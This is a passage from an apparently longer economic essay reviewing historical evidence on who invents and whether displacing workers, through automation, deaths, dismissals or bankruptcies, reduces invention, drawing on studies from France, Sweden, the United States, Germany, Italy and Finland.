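Evidence from France suggests that a small educated minority drove economic growth. Squicciarini and Voigtländer's *Human Capital and Industrialization* (2014) uses a publisher's list of more than 8,000 subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, an eighteenth-century compendium of science and crafts. Subscribers per head in almost 200 cities serve as a measure of how many people there followed science and technology. Cities with more subscribers per head grew faster between 1750 and 1850, and the link became stronger once French industry began to grow rapidly. Literacy was higher in richer places but did not predict growth.

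Subscribers were often rich, so their wealth might explain the result. To check this, Squicciarini and Voigtländer looked at noble families, and found that their presence predicted growth only where there were also many subscribers. In a survey of more than 14,000 French firms from 1839 to 1847, they found that firms were more productive in places with more subscribers, but only in industries with many new inventions.

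This is evidence about who adopted new techniques, and only indirectly about who invented them. Mechanical skill could be scarce even if average literacy was unimportant. A well-read mill owner in Rouen could learn from books that a better machine existed, but getting it to run took mechanical skill. In the 1750s the Rouen cotton industry depended on skilled workmen whom John Holker had brought from Lancashire. As late as 1840, most directors and foremen in the cotton mills around Vienna were English or Scottish.

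A second case comes from Sweden, where nearly everyone could read and, after 1884, patents were cheap. Berger and Prawitz (2024), in *Inventors among the "Impoverished Sophisticate"*, matched Swedish patents up to 1914 with census records. About 40 percent of inventors belonged to an elite that made up 2 percent of the population, and this elite received more than half of all patents. Its members were about 33 times as likely to be inventors as other Swedes. Basic schooling and cheap patents are therefore not enough to spread invention evenly.

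But Berger and Prawitz define the elite by the inventor's own occupation, and they include engineers and factory owners. Someone who rose from a workshop by inventing could therefore be counted as elite. Frans Wilhelm Lindqvist, a soldier's son and metal worker, invented a paraffin stove and founded the Primus company. Still, the children of the elite were far more likely to become inventors. Even by this definition, 60 percent of Swedish inventors were outside the elite.

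### From workshops to laboratories in the United States

Patents were cheap in the United States. Sokoloff and Khan (1990), in *The Democratization of Invention During Early Industrialization*, studied patents there from 1790 to 1846 and concluded that the skills needed for a patentable invention were widespread in the population. As markets grew, more people began to invent. Newcomers accounted for most of the first rise in patenting, and people who had invested more heavily in inventing became more important later.

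Ordinary people could have held many patents and still contributed little, if those patents were trivial. Khan and Sokoloff, in *Schemes of Practical Utility* (1993), therefore looked at 160 inventors credited with important discoveries up to 1865. They too had unexceptional schooling and technical skills. A later study by Khan and Sokoloff extended the period to 1930 and found that most great American inventors had only limited schooling until late in the nineteenth century. Many earned money by selling their patent rights. Inventors without capital could do this in America because officials examined each application for novelty, which gave buyers some assurance that the patent was worth having.

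Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2024), in *Inventing Modern Invention*, digitised about 1.6 million US patents and matched inventors from 1856 to 1945 to their census returns. Blue-collar workers and mechanics still dominated invention in the nineteenth century. Machinists often shared patents with factory operatives, and operatives also shared them with carpenters or labourers. Farmers appeared often enough that Hartog and colleagues left them out of their list of pairings.

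The pattern changed abruptly in the 1920s. By the 1940s, engineers were 0.7 percent of the US workforce and received 25 percent of patents, about 47 times as many per head as everyone else. The typical partners on a patent were now two kinds of engineer, or a chemist and a chemical engineer. People reported their own occupations to the census, so some mechanics may just have started calling themselves engineers. Hartog and colleagues tested this by adding to the engineers the occupations from which people commonly moved into engineering, and the sudden rise remained.

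Much of this new work took place in company laboratories. In 1885 the head of the patent department at American Bell, the telephone company, advised that it would never pay to employ professional inventors. Firms changed their minds after the First World War, during which a blockade had cut them off from German dyes and chemicals. By 1940 laboratories accounted for about 40 percent of engineers' patents. Laboratory inventors worked in teams, which were more likely than lone inventors without an engineering background to combine kinds of technology that nobody had combined before. Teams without a firm behind them were no more likely to do so than those lone inventors.

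*The Role of Independent Invention in U.S. Technological Development* (Nicholas 2010) found that independent inventors remained an important source of good patents between 1880 and 1930, and that they still received roughly half of all US patents around the end of that period. *The Sources of Invention* (Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman 1958) traced the origins of 61 major inventions, mostly from the twentieth century, and attributed more than half to individuals who did the pioneering work without the backing of a research institution.

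That count is evidence against the idea that only big laboratories can produce important inventions, but it is weaker evidence that anyone can. Frank Whittle, the British inventor of the jet engine, was an air force officer with a Cambridge degree. Chester Carlson, who invented the photocopying process called xerography, had studied physics and worked in a company's patent department. King Gillette, who thought of the disposable razor blade, was a travelling salesman, but he needed an engineer named William Nickerson to work out how to make one. The count also depends on which inventions the three economists chose, and on crediting whoever started an invention rather than the firm that spent years making it usable.

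By then schooling had become the main route to becoming an inventor. In *The Rise of American Ingenuity* (2017), Ufuk Akcigit, John Grigsby and Tom Nicholas linked US patents to the censuses of 1880 to 1940. Inventors were better educated than other people and more often had well-off fathers, but among people with similar education, the father's income made little difference. A machinist's talented son could still become an inventor if he stayed at school, but if he left at fourteen he had a smaller chance than his grandfather would have had.

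### One in two thousand

Few British workers were inventors, judging by Hanlon's data. From 1830 to 1849, 4,215 people whose main occupation Hanlon could determine took out patents. About eight million people worked in Britain around 1840, so this was roughly one patentee for every 2,000 workers. Adding inventors who never patented, in the proportion that Meisenzahl and Mokyr found, would raise this to about one in 1,100. Their sample is not representative of all inventors, so the second figure is only a guide.

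Suppose all 4,215 patentees came from the most skilled 5 percent of the workforce. That group had about 400,000 members, so roughly one in 100 would have taken out a patent. Britain could then have lost the other 95 percent of its workers without losing any patentees. But losing the 400,000 would have meant losing the inventors too, unless someone had known in advance who they were. The assumption is too simple, since gentlemen and clergymen also invented things, but it shows why the small number of inventors does not by itself prove that displacement is harmless, because the harm depends on whether displacement reaches the group they come from.

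Some evidence suggests that the size of this pool mattered. Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda argue that Britain mechanised first because it already had more workers who could build, maintain and refine machines, as *The Last Crusade*, an essay on the Progress Forum, reports. In *Engineering Growth*, William Maloney and Felipe Valencia Caicedo found that US counties with more engineers in 1880 are richer today. A county one standard deviation above the average in engineers has an income about 10 percent higher. The result holds when they allow for literacy and the numbers of lawyers and doctors, and when they use the founding of land-grant colleges, which an 1862 law funded, to isolate differences in engineering that local prosperity did not cause. A county's capacity for patenting adds about another 10 percent, which suggests that engineers raised incomes by installing and adapting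 other people's inventions as well as by inventing.

### Spinners, weavers and telephone operators

The people these inventions displaced were mostly outside that pool. Hand spinning was the main paid work of English women before the spinning machines. Craig Muldrew's *"Th'ancient Distaff" and "Whirling Spindle"* (2012) estimates that it employed over a million women and children by the mid-eighteenth century, many of them part-time and at home. Machines took over most of the work within a few decades of the 1770s. The new mills employed some women and children, but most of the mills were in the north, while spinners had lived all over the country. Benjamin Schneider's *Technological Unemployment in the British Industrial Revolution* (2023) finds that the loss of work persisted in many places into the 1830s. Of all the historical cases, this comes closest to lasting idleness on a large scale.

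Handloom weavers gained at first, because cheap machine-made yarn gave them more to weave. George Wood's *The History of Wages in the Cotton Trade* (1910) estimates that there were about 240,000 of them in cotton in both 1820 and 1830. Their number then fell to about 43,000 by 1850 as power looms spread. Their pay had collapsed much earlier, partly because the trade was easy to enter and too many people had entered it. Older weavers tended to stay at their looms and grow poorer, while younger people went into factories or other work. The gains came later and went largely to other people, such as the weavers' children who, according to Mokyr and colleagues, became engineers and telegraph operators.

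The best evidence on individual lives concerns American telephone operators, who connected calls by hand. Almon Strowger, an undertaker, patented an automatic telephone exchange in 1891, but AT&T converted most of its exchanges to mechanical switching much later, city by city. *Answering the Call of Automation* (James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, 2024) compares cities that had switched with cities that had not. Telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women, and when a city switched, the number of young operators there fell by 50 to 80 percent.

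Overall employment did not fall among the next generation of young women, because jobs for typists, secretaries and waitresses grew enough to replace those lost to automation. But ten years later, the existing operators were more likely than similar women elsewhere to have a lower-paid occupation or no job.

### Whether invention slowed

Invention did not slow in any of these periods. Hanlon's count of patentees with a known main occupation rose from 652 in 1770–1789 to 1,209 in the next twenty years, while the spinners were losing their work. It reached 1,802 in 1810–1829 and 4,215 in 1830–1849, when hand weaving was collapsing. By then every broad occupational group was patenting more, not only engineers. In the United States, the share of patents that combined kinds of technology for the first time rose quickly between 1920 and 1950, a period that includes the decades in which AT&T replaced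 its operators. Meanwhile, the company opened Bell Labs, one of the largest industrial laboratories in the world.

The growth in patents is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that the next advances would have come largely from the people who lost their work, because losing their inventions should at least have slowed that growth. The weak claim could still be true, because a small loss would not be visible in the patent totals. If the 240,000 cotton weavers had patented at the national rate of one in 2,000, about 120 of them would have taken out patents between 1830 and 1849. Losing all 120 would have lowered the total by 3 percent, too little to detect in a figure that more than doubled.

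Some textile workers did invent. James Hargreaves, who built the spinning jenny, was a handloom weaver. Another weaver, Thomas Johnson, devised a machine for dressing the warp (stiffening the lengthwise threads with paste), which removed one of the main obstacles to the power loom and so helped make his own trade obsolete. These examples show that p was above zero for weavers, but they are too few to estimate its size.

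The record is an even poorer guide to what was lost when spinners and operators were displaced, because nearly all of them were women, and women had little chance to be inventors. An English wife's earnings and movable property belonged to her husband until Parliament changed the law in 1870 and 1882, so a patent in her own name would have brought her little. In the United States, Hartog and colleagues found that women's participation in invention was far lower in the new system of engineers and laboratories than in the older one of craftsmen. A society loses almost no ideas by displacing a group whose ideas it barely uses. The loss could be greater where the displaced people have the education and legal standing to invent.

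The machines also enlarged the group that inventors came from. Each new mill needed people to build, install and repair its equipment, so demand for mechanics grew while demand for spinners and weavers fell. In these historical cases, automation displaced people outside that group and created more work for people inside it, so the cases don't show what would have happened if the machines had replaced the mechanics too.

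The closest case is that of American craftsmen, whose share of patents shrank after 1920. New combinations of technologies still became more common, which suggests that even the class that had dominated invention was replaceable. But educating its replacements took decades. The share of Americans finishing secondary school rose from 6 percent in 1900 to 30 percent in 1930, and college enrolment rose from 4 percent of eighteen-year-olds in 1900 to 16 percent in 1940. The craftsmen had also mostly lost their place as inventors rather than their jobs, and could still make and repair what the laboratories designed.

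## How much rests on a few inventors, and whether others replace them

When laboratory engineers took over from American craftsmen, one large group of inventors replaced another. This is only weak evidence that individual inventors can be replaced, and a few individuals produce much of what any group invents. How much displacement slows progress therefore depends on whether those few are displaced and, if they are, whether others do their work.

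### How unequal inventors are

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted papers by chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there were about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. If this rule held exactly and nobody wrote more than 100 papers, 61 percent of authors would write a single paper each and together produce 19 percent of all papers. The 5 percent who wrote 11 or more would produce 44 percent, and the top 1 percent would produce about 19 percent.

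Citations are uneven even among eminent scientists' papers. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, examined papers that leading life scientists published in the five years before they died. The papers eventually received 70 citations on average, but half received 35 or fewer, and one received 6,598. Patents also cluster in a few firms. Di Addario, Feng and Serafinelli (2025), in *Inventors' Coworker Networks and Innovation*, followed 7,666 firms in central and north-eastern Italy, and 90 percent never applied for a European patent.

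Inequality in inventive output does not by itself show that displacing ordinary workers would not reduce invention. Suppose a hypothetical country has a million workers, of whom 1,000 are top inventors. Of these inventors, 900 are among the country's 100,000 technical workers, and the other 100 are among its 900,000 remaining workers. In each row of the table, a tenth of the workforce is displaced.

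| Who loses their work | Expected top inventors among them |
|---|---|
| 100,000 workers chosen at random | 100 |
| 100,000 of the non-technical workers | 11 |
| All 100,000 technical workers | 900 |

Output is equally concentrated in every row. The rows differ in the share of contributors among the displaced, which is p in the loss formula.

Concentration makes the outcome harder to predict. If ten of the top 1,000 inventors account for most of the value, displacing a tenth of all workers at random has a 35 percent chance of removing none of the ten and a 26 percent chance of removing two or more. But employers don't choose at random. If a laboratory dismissed a tenth of Lotka's authors and picked only people with one paper, it would lose about 3 percent of its papers, assuming past output predicts future output. That assumption is doubtful for young researchers, since almost everyone who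 has published 50 papers once had only one.

### Inventions made twice

Losing even a great inventor does little to slow progress if somebody else was about to make the same invention. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. They argued in 1922 that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor, according to AcaWiki's summary, *Are Inventions Inevitable?* Another sociologist, Robert Merton, found 261 cases in 1961. Merton noted that people had been rediscovering the idea of multiple discovery since at least the early nineteenth century, according to Brian Potter's essay *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). The legal scholar Mark Lemley applied the argument to patent law in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*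 (2012).

The telephone is the usual example of simultaneous invention. According to an extract from Potter's essay on the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025), Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office a few hours before Elisha Gray on 14 February 1876, and the companies holding their respective rights fought until 1879. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880, and Frank Whittle and Germany's Hans von Ohain both developed jet engines.

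Clancy objects in *How common is independent discovery?* that these lists show duplication is possible but not how common it is, because nobody compiled them from a full survey of ideas. Potter's essay gives Clancy's own estimates of the duplication rate as 2 to 3 percent for scientific discoveries and 8 percent per decade for inventions. These low rates probably understate how replaceable inventors are. People usually stop working on a problem once they read the answer, so most of those who would have been second leave no record.

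Duplicate inventions can also differ in important ways. An article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes "paper twins", pairs of scientific papers reporting the same discovery, and says some pairs match more closely than others. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented an integrated circuit in 1959, but Kilby's used fine wires to join its parts, while Noyce's had metal connections laid down on the chip itself, which made it far easier to manufacture. Without Noyce, the world would still have had the integrated circuit by Ogburn and Thomas's way of counting, but it might have waited longer for a cheap one.

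The loss depends on how much later someone else would have produced the same invention. Suppose an invention is worth $1 million a year for 20 years, until something better replaces it. If a rival would have produced it two years later, losing the inventor costs $2 million of the $20 million, so replaceability, r, is 0.9. If the rival would have produced it ten years later, r is 0.5. For the telephone, where the gap was a few hours, r was practically 1.

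Bell was replaceable because Gray was working on the same problem. A list of duplicate inventions therefore doesn't show what happens when Bell and Gray both lose their workshops. Better evidence comes from events that removed scientists or inventors, in varying numbers, for reasons unrelated to their work.

### When star scientists die

A sudden death removes one scientist but leaves the laboratory, colleagues and grant system in place. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) began with 10,349 American life scientists, about 5 percent of the profession, who stood out for their grants, citations, patents or prizes. Of these, 112 died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. They left an average of 47 coauthors each on the faculties of American medical schools. The study matched these coauthors with similar scientists whose own star collaborators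 were still alive.

After a star's death, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output of papers fell by 5 to 8 percent and stayed lower. Across 47 coauthors, that is equivalent to losing the output of two to four average coauthors, in addition to the star's own. Output did not fall significantly more for recent and close collaborators, so losing help on current projects can't be the whole explanation. Nor did it fall more for coauthors of stars with good connections to the funding agency. It fell most for people who worked on similar topics to the star, which suggests that they had lost a source of ideas. Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, used a new measure of intellectual distance between collaborators and likewise found that high-quality output fell significantly only among those intellectually close to the dead scientist.

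Looking only at coauthors makes stars seem irreplaceable, because it leaves out everyone who might take their place. Azoulay and colleagues therefore followed whole subfields in their 2019 study of 452 stars who died between 1975 and 2003, some suddenly and some after an illness. They used software that compares the wording and keywords of papers to identify 3,076 subfields in which these scientists had recently worked, then compared them with about 31,000 similar subfields whose stars had lived.

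Collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the affected subfields, while other researchers published 8.6 percent more. Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers there, so total output rose by about 5 percent, although the estimate is imprecise enough that the true change could be zero. The other researchers' extra papers took about five years to fully offset the drop in collaborators' papers.

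Most of the newcomers came from other fields rather than from the star's established competitors. They drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that living stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep rivals out. Outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Fewer entered when the star's surviving collaborators were close-knit or controlled access to funding and journals.

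This is good evidence that a subfield can survive the loss of its leading scientist, and may even become more open to new ideas, but it does not show that science as a whole lost nothing. The counts leave out the star's own papers, before and after the death, so the outsiders made up for what the collaborators stopped writing, but not necessarily for what the star would have written. The fields that the newcomers left may also have shrunk, which the comparison would not detect. And the average star died at about 60, with well over 100 papers published, whereas automation that keeps people out of junior posts would remove scientists at the start of their careers.

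### Dismissals and the draft

Larger losses are harder to recover from. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities, and a decade later Allied bombs destroyed many of the universities' buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) compared the two shocks. Losing 10 percent of scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output was still lower in the long run. Losing 10 percent of buildings and equipment lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and that effect did not last.

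According to two earlier Waldinger studies that Yoon cites in *Inventors and Firm Innovation*, the scientists who stayed behind do not seem to have become less productive, but doctoral students suffered when the stars training them left. These results suggest that the departments' lasting loss was the scientists who left and the students they would have trained. German universities also had unusually poor replacements to choose from, because the government had excluded the same kinds of people everywhere.

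But the United States gained part of what Germany lost. In *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger compared American patenting in the fields of chemists who had fled to the United States with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patents by American inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields, mainly because new researchers entered them. NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014) reports that the effect lasted into the 1950s. These chemists had lost their posts but found new ones where they could continue their research, so their case is better evidence about displaced people who find similar work than about people who remain idle.

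Yoon used the American draft of the First World War to study how losing inventors affects firms. About 2.8 million men served in 1917 and 1918, and a lottery decided the order in which the army called them. Yoon linked patents to census and military records, and found that inventors between 21 and 30 served at over five times the rate of older ones. Yoon could therefore compare firms that had relied on inventors in their twenties with those that had relied on older ones. Yoon left out arms manufacturers and weapons patents to keep war contracts from distorting the results.

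| Inventors lost | Estimated effect of a 10 percent loss |
|---|---|
| The firm's own inventors | 12 percent fewer patents at the firm |
| Inventors in the same county | No significant change at the firm |
| Inventors in the same industry | 8 percent more patents at the firm |
| Inventors in an industry, counting all its firms | 25 percent more new inventors, 21 percent more new firms, no significant change in total patents |

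A firm that lost a tenth of its inventors lost more than a tenth of its patents. The inventors who stayed evidently did not make up for their absent colleagues, and may have worked less well without them. Firms lost the most when the absent inventors had been among the most productive. But the industry as a whole replaced what it had lost, because people and firms that had never patented in it began to do so. So r was near zero for the firm and near 1 for the industry. Progress depends on the industry's value, though an employer or a town may care more about the firm's.

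The 8 percent gain for firms when others in their industry lost inventors averages opposite effects. Firms that had patented more than the median before the war gained 8 percent, apparently because they had fewer competitors. Less innovative firms lost 8 percent, probably because they had relied on ideas from the inventors who left.

Yoon also found that firms did not patent less in counties where more men of draft age lived, whether or not those men were inventors. This is rare direct evidence on ordinary workers, and it goes against the idea that inventors depend heavily on the people around them. But it covers only two years, and Yoon could not see which firms the men had worked for. Small improvements on the shop floor would also not show up in patents.

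Few firms lost a tenth of their inventors. Only about 4 percent of inventors aged 21 to 30 served, so Yoon's estimates scale up the effect of much smaller losses. Most potential newcomers were still at home and could enter an industry that had lost people. If automation removed half of an industry's inventors and also the jobs in which newcomers learn the trade, there would be no reason to expect the same recovery.

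### Inventors who lose their jobs

Most displaced inventors can invent again, so their case is milder than that of the scientists who died. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye (2024) followed American inventors whose employers filed for bankruptcy between 1980 and 2015. On average, the inventors' productivity was 3 to 4 percent lower in the ten years after the filing than in the ten years before, and the drop was largest in the first three years.

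Part of the damage came from the break-up of teams. Inventors who had shared every patent with colleagues at the bankrupt firm lost 6 percent more of their patents than those who had shared none, and 10 percent more of their citations per patent. Two years after the bankruptcy, people who had patented only in teams were 12 percentage points less likely to still be filing patents. That gap is 18 percent of the average rate, which implies that about two-thirds of all the affected inventors were still filing, though some of the others would have stopped even without the bankruptcy. Inventors did better if former teammates moved with them or if an industrial company bought the firm, and worse if the firm was liquidated.

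In *Economic Crises, the Mobility of Displaced Inventors, and Regional Resilience*, Haller (2022) traced inventors at 110 American firms that had closed, gone bankrupt, merged or been taken over, including Kodak, General Motors and Motorola. About 25 percent of the inventors left while their firm was declining and later patented for another firm. Another 17 percent left while their firm was still growing and also patented elsewhere. The remaining 58 percent never patented for a new firm.

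Haller found that the share of inventors who patented again ranged from 20 percent in some regions to 70 percent in others. It was high in Silicon Valley, Seattle and Austin, and low in much of the old industrial Midwest and Northeast. Inventors did better in cities with many kinds of technology, where an optics specialist, for example, might find work in a different industry. The most productive inventors were the most likely to move away, so a city could lose inventors who stayed in the country.

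The 58 percent who never patented for a new firm include people who retired, moved into management, or stayed with their firm until the records ended, so the figure doesn't measure how many inventors were lost. Haller's data also don't distinguish inventors who were dismissed from those who chose to leave. But the people who stopped seem to have invented less to begin with. Inventors who left a declining firm and patented elsewhere averaged 5.3 patents, against 3.2 for the whole sample. Haller's averages imply that the 58 percent had only about 2.5 each, or about 45 percent of all the patents.

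Firms that hire displaced inventors can gain a good deal from them. Di Addario and colleagues studied plant closures in a prosperous part of Italy, full of small specialised manufacturers, where about 450 inventors lost their jobs. They identified 633 firms connected to these inventors, meaning that at least one employee had worked with one of them in the previous five years. Over the five years from the closure, the connected firms applied for an average of 0.095 more patents a year than they otherwise would have (0.27 standard deviations), a large increase given that the average firm applied for only 0.038 a year.

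Much of the gain came from knowledge that the newcomers passed on. Hiring a connected inventor raised a firm's applications by about 0.6 a year, and more than half of the additional applications named only other employees. Firms in the same town and industry that had no link to the inventor showed no significant change.

These estimates show where displaced inventors' knowledge went, but not whether Italy gained by the closures, because nobody knows how many patents the closed plants would have filed. Akcigit and Goldschlag also found that inventors produce less at large, old firms than at young ones, so a displaced inventor can return to a well-paid job and still invent less than before.

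### When a lost inventor is a lost invention

The studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. Firms, departments and close collaborators usually suffer when they lose an inventor, but the wider field often recovers if other capable people know about the problem and have the means to work on it. An invention is more likely to arrive much later or never if few people were working on the problem, or if the same event removed most of them.

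As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose that 1,000 displaced inventors would have made 1,000 more inventions in their old jobs. Using Haller's proportions, assume that those who never patent again would have made 450 of these, and that the rest invent as much as they would have. If newcomers soon make nine-tenths of the missing inventions, society loses 45. If automation has also closed the laboratories and junior posts that newcomers would have needed, society could lose nearly all 450. This nearly tenfold difference comes entirely from how many of the missing inventions newcomers make.

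Most displaced workers are not inventors. The averages reported by Di Addario and colleagues imply that, in the closures they studied, about 4 in 1,000 displaced workers with former colleagues at the sampled firms had ever applied for a European patent. (Their text gives 0.004 percent for all displaced workers, probably a slip for 0.4 percent.) At that rate, a million displaced workers would include about 4,000 inventors. That is enough to take the weak claim seriously, but far too few to support the strong one if other people make most of the same inventions. The count leaves out anyone who would have made their first invention later.

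## People with the ability to invent who never did

Counting the inventors among displaced workers leaves out people who could have invented something but never did. Economists have good evidence that there are many such people, so a displaced cashier or clerk might well be one. But the same evidence suggests that most of them missed their chance in childhood or early adulthood, often before they had a job.

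### Children with the same marks and different chances

In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2017), Bell, Chetty and colleagues identified 1.2 million inventors by linking patent records to American tax records using inventors' names, cities and states. These included employees whose firms owned the patents. To study inventors' childhoods, they looked at 16.4 million people born from 1980 to 1984 whose parents had claimed them on a tax return. By 2014, 34,973 of them had become inventors, about 2 in 1,000.

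Among children of the richest 1 percent of parents, 8 in 1,000 became inventors, ten times the rate among children from families with below-median incomes. The pattern is much the same for highly cited patents, so the gap isn't just due to trivial ones. Lack of money can't fully explain it, because the rate rises by 22 percent even as family income goes from about $193,000 to about $420,000 a year.

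Differences in ability, as measured by early mathematics marks, explain only part of why rich children are more likely to become inventors. Bell and colleagues studied the school records of about 430,000 New York City children, 452 of whom became inventors. In the richest fifth of these families, 1.93 children in 1,000 became inventors, against 0.52 in 1,000 in the rest. They then gave more weight to the high scorers among the lower-income children, so that both groups had the same spread of marks in third-grade mathematics, at about age eight. This raised the lower-income rate to 0.96 in 1,000, which closed 31 percent of the gap. Among children with marks in the top 5 percent, those from richer families were still more than twice as likely to become inventors.

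Eighth-grade marks account for 48 percent of the gap in invention rates between richer and poorer children. Poorer children may fall further behind as they grow up, or, as Bell and colleagues acknowledge, later tests may measure ability better. Marks explain much less of the gap between the sexes. Only 18 percent of inventors born in 1980 are women, yet girls and boys had nearly the same third-grade marks, which account for 2.4 percent of the difference.

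Most of the sorting by family income happens before about age 20. At the ten colleges whose students are most likely to invent, 7.1 percent of students from the richest 1 percent of families became inventors, compared with 4.0 percent of students from families with below-median income. The tenfold gap shrinks to less than twofold at these colleges, although the poor students who get into them are not typical of poor children.

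### Growing up near inventors

Bell and colleagues attribute much of the remaining difference to exposure to inventors during childhood. Inventors' children are nine times as likely as other children to become inventors, but they could have inherited the ability. To separate the two explanations, Bell and colleagues used the patent office's 445 narrow classes of technology. A child might inherit a talent for engineering, but is unlikely to inherit one specific to modulators rather than oscillators. Nearly 1 in 1,000 inventors' children patented in their father's class, while fewer than 0.2 in 1,000 patented in the class most similar to it. Children also tended to patent in the same classes as their neighbours.

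This is strong evidence that exposure affects what people invent. It doesn't show that exposure makes them inventors, since they might otherwise have invented something else. To test whether it does, Bell and colleagues studied children whose families moved once between areas. Suppose two children move from New Orleans to Austin, where inventors are much more common, one at age 5 and the other at 15. The younger child will spend ten more years of childhood in Austin. If families that move early are otherwise like families that move late, a difference in how often their children become inventors must come from the extra years.

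Children who moved to inventive areas at a younger age were more likely to become inventors. Bell and colleagues estimate that growing up in Austin rather than New Orleans raises a child's chance of becoming an inventor by 37 percent, and that this kind of exposure explains about three-quarters of the relationship between an area's patent rate and how many of its children invent. The assumption about families is the weak point. Earlier research on earnings supports it, but inventors are so rare that a comparison of brothers and sisters who moved at different ages was inconclusive.

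The effect of exposure also seems to depend on who the inventors are. Girls were more likely to become inventors if they grew up in areas with more female inventors, while the number of male inventors nearby made little difference. An area does not have to be rich to produce many inventors. Children from Detroit are among the most likely to become inventors, despite the city's relatively low incomes.

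### How much invention is missing

Barriers to becoming an inventor probably keep out brilliant people as well as mediocre ones. Bell and colleagues found that the women, minorities and people from poorer families who do become inventors earn the same as other inventors or less, and are no more likely to have highly cited patents. Standard models of career choice predict that they would be better than average, because barriers would deter people with modest prospects while the most gifted pushed through. In that case, the missing inventors would matter little. The most likely explanation for the finding is that people who never come across invention as a career miss it however talented they are. Discrimination against those who do become inventors could also hold down their earnings and citations, hiding some of their ability.

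Bell and colleagues call the people who could have made important inventions "lost Einsteins". If everyone invented at the same rate as men from the richest fifth of families, the United States would have 4.04 times as many inventors. Nine-tenths of them would be women or come from the other four-fifths of families. With the exponents used earlier for the idea production function, four times as many equally good researchers would eventually raise productivity by about 59 percent.

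That estimate is generous because it counts every patentee as a researcher and ignores what the extra inventors would otherwise have done. Bell and colleagues warn that the country might not be better off if these people left their current careers, and that so many new inventors might reduce the value of each one's work.

The gap also exists in Finland, which has free universities and less inequality than the United States. In *Parental Education and Invention* (2023), Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues studied 1.45 million Finns born between the early 1950s and 1981, of whom 9,844 became inventors. Children of the richest parents were about ten times as likely to invent as children of the poorest, much as in the United States. Most of this difference disappeared when the researchers compared children whose parents had similar education.

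Educated parents may differ from others in many ways, so Aghion and colleagues estimated the effect of parents' education using the opening of new universities, which made it easier for people born nearby to get a degree. In families where a parent took a master's degree because a university was closer, the child's chance of inventing rose by about 3.3 percentage points, roughly five times the average chance of 0.67 percent. This estimate applies only to families whose choices depended on distance. Finland replaced its selective schools with comprehensive ones in the 1970s, and parents' education appears to have had less influence on whether children who attended the new schools became inventors.

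Ability matters too. An earlier paper by the same economists, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017), reports that IQ accounted for 66 percent of the variation their model explained in who became an inventor, and parents' education for 16 percent. The model may explain only a small part of the differences between people, but the result is a reason to doubt that anyone could have become an inventor with the right upbringing.

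### Talent lost at the start of a career

Some people lose their chance later. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Agarwal and Gaule followed 4,710 people who took part in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, between 1981 and 2000. Each additional point a contestant scored, out of a possible 42, was associated with 2.6 percent more mathematical publications later in life, so the score is a useful measure of talent.

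Agarwal and Gaule then compared contestants with the same score from different countries. Those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely than those from high-income countries to take a doctorate in mathematics, and they produced 34 percent fewer publications and received 56 percent fewer citations. If contestants from poorer countries had done as well as equally talented ones from rich countries, the whole group would have produced about 10 percent more publications and received 17 percent more citations.

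These teenagers had already proved their ability, so a lack of early schooling can't explain much of the gap. Poor universities at home and the need to earn money are plausible reasons. Some may have trained for the contest without wanting to become mathematicians. Agarwal and Gaule found no sign that medallists from the poorer countries had gone into other academic fields or visible industry jobs instead, but they couldn't rule out that many were doing something else of value.

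The largest estimate of what wasted talent costs an economy comes from *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues, 2019). White men made up 94 percent of American doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62 percent in 2010. Hsieh and colleagues assumed that women's and Black men's inborn talent, relative to white men's, had not changed in those 50 years. If so, many people in 1960 were in the wrong occupation.

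Hsieh and colleagues model three possible reasons for this. Discrimination at work acts like a tax on pay, barriers to education and training make skills more expensive to acquire, and preferences or social norms make some occupations less attractive. They separated the first two by following people of different ages, because a poor education affects one generation for its whole working life, whereas discrimination by employers affects all generations working at the time.

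Depending on the version of the model, better use of talent explains 20 to 40 percent of the growth in US market output per person from 1960 to 2010. If output per person grew by about 2 percent a year, that is 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points a year. In the main version, lower barriers to education and training explain 36 percent of growth, and less discrimination at work explains 8 percent. The lower end comes from assuming that people differ only in which jobs they like, not in which jobs they are good at.

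Most of these gains do not come from inventions. A woman who becomes a surgeon instead of a secretary raises output even if she never devises a new operation. Part of the gain comes from women moving into paid work from unpaid work at home, which market output does not count. The result is therefore better evidence that wasting talent reduces an economy's output than that it reduces the number of new ideas.

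### What follows for displaced adults

In the loss formula, p is the share of displaced people who would have contributed if they had kept their jobs. The lost Einsteins are people who would have invented with a different childhood. Among a million displaced adults who resemble the Americans that Bell and colleagues followed from childhood, about 2,100 would have patented by their early thirties. If they had all invented at the rate of men from the richest fifth of families, about 8,600 would have. The difference of 6,500 is a real loss, but it already existed while all million were working. Attributing it to automation would make p four times too high.

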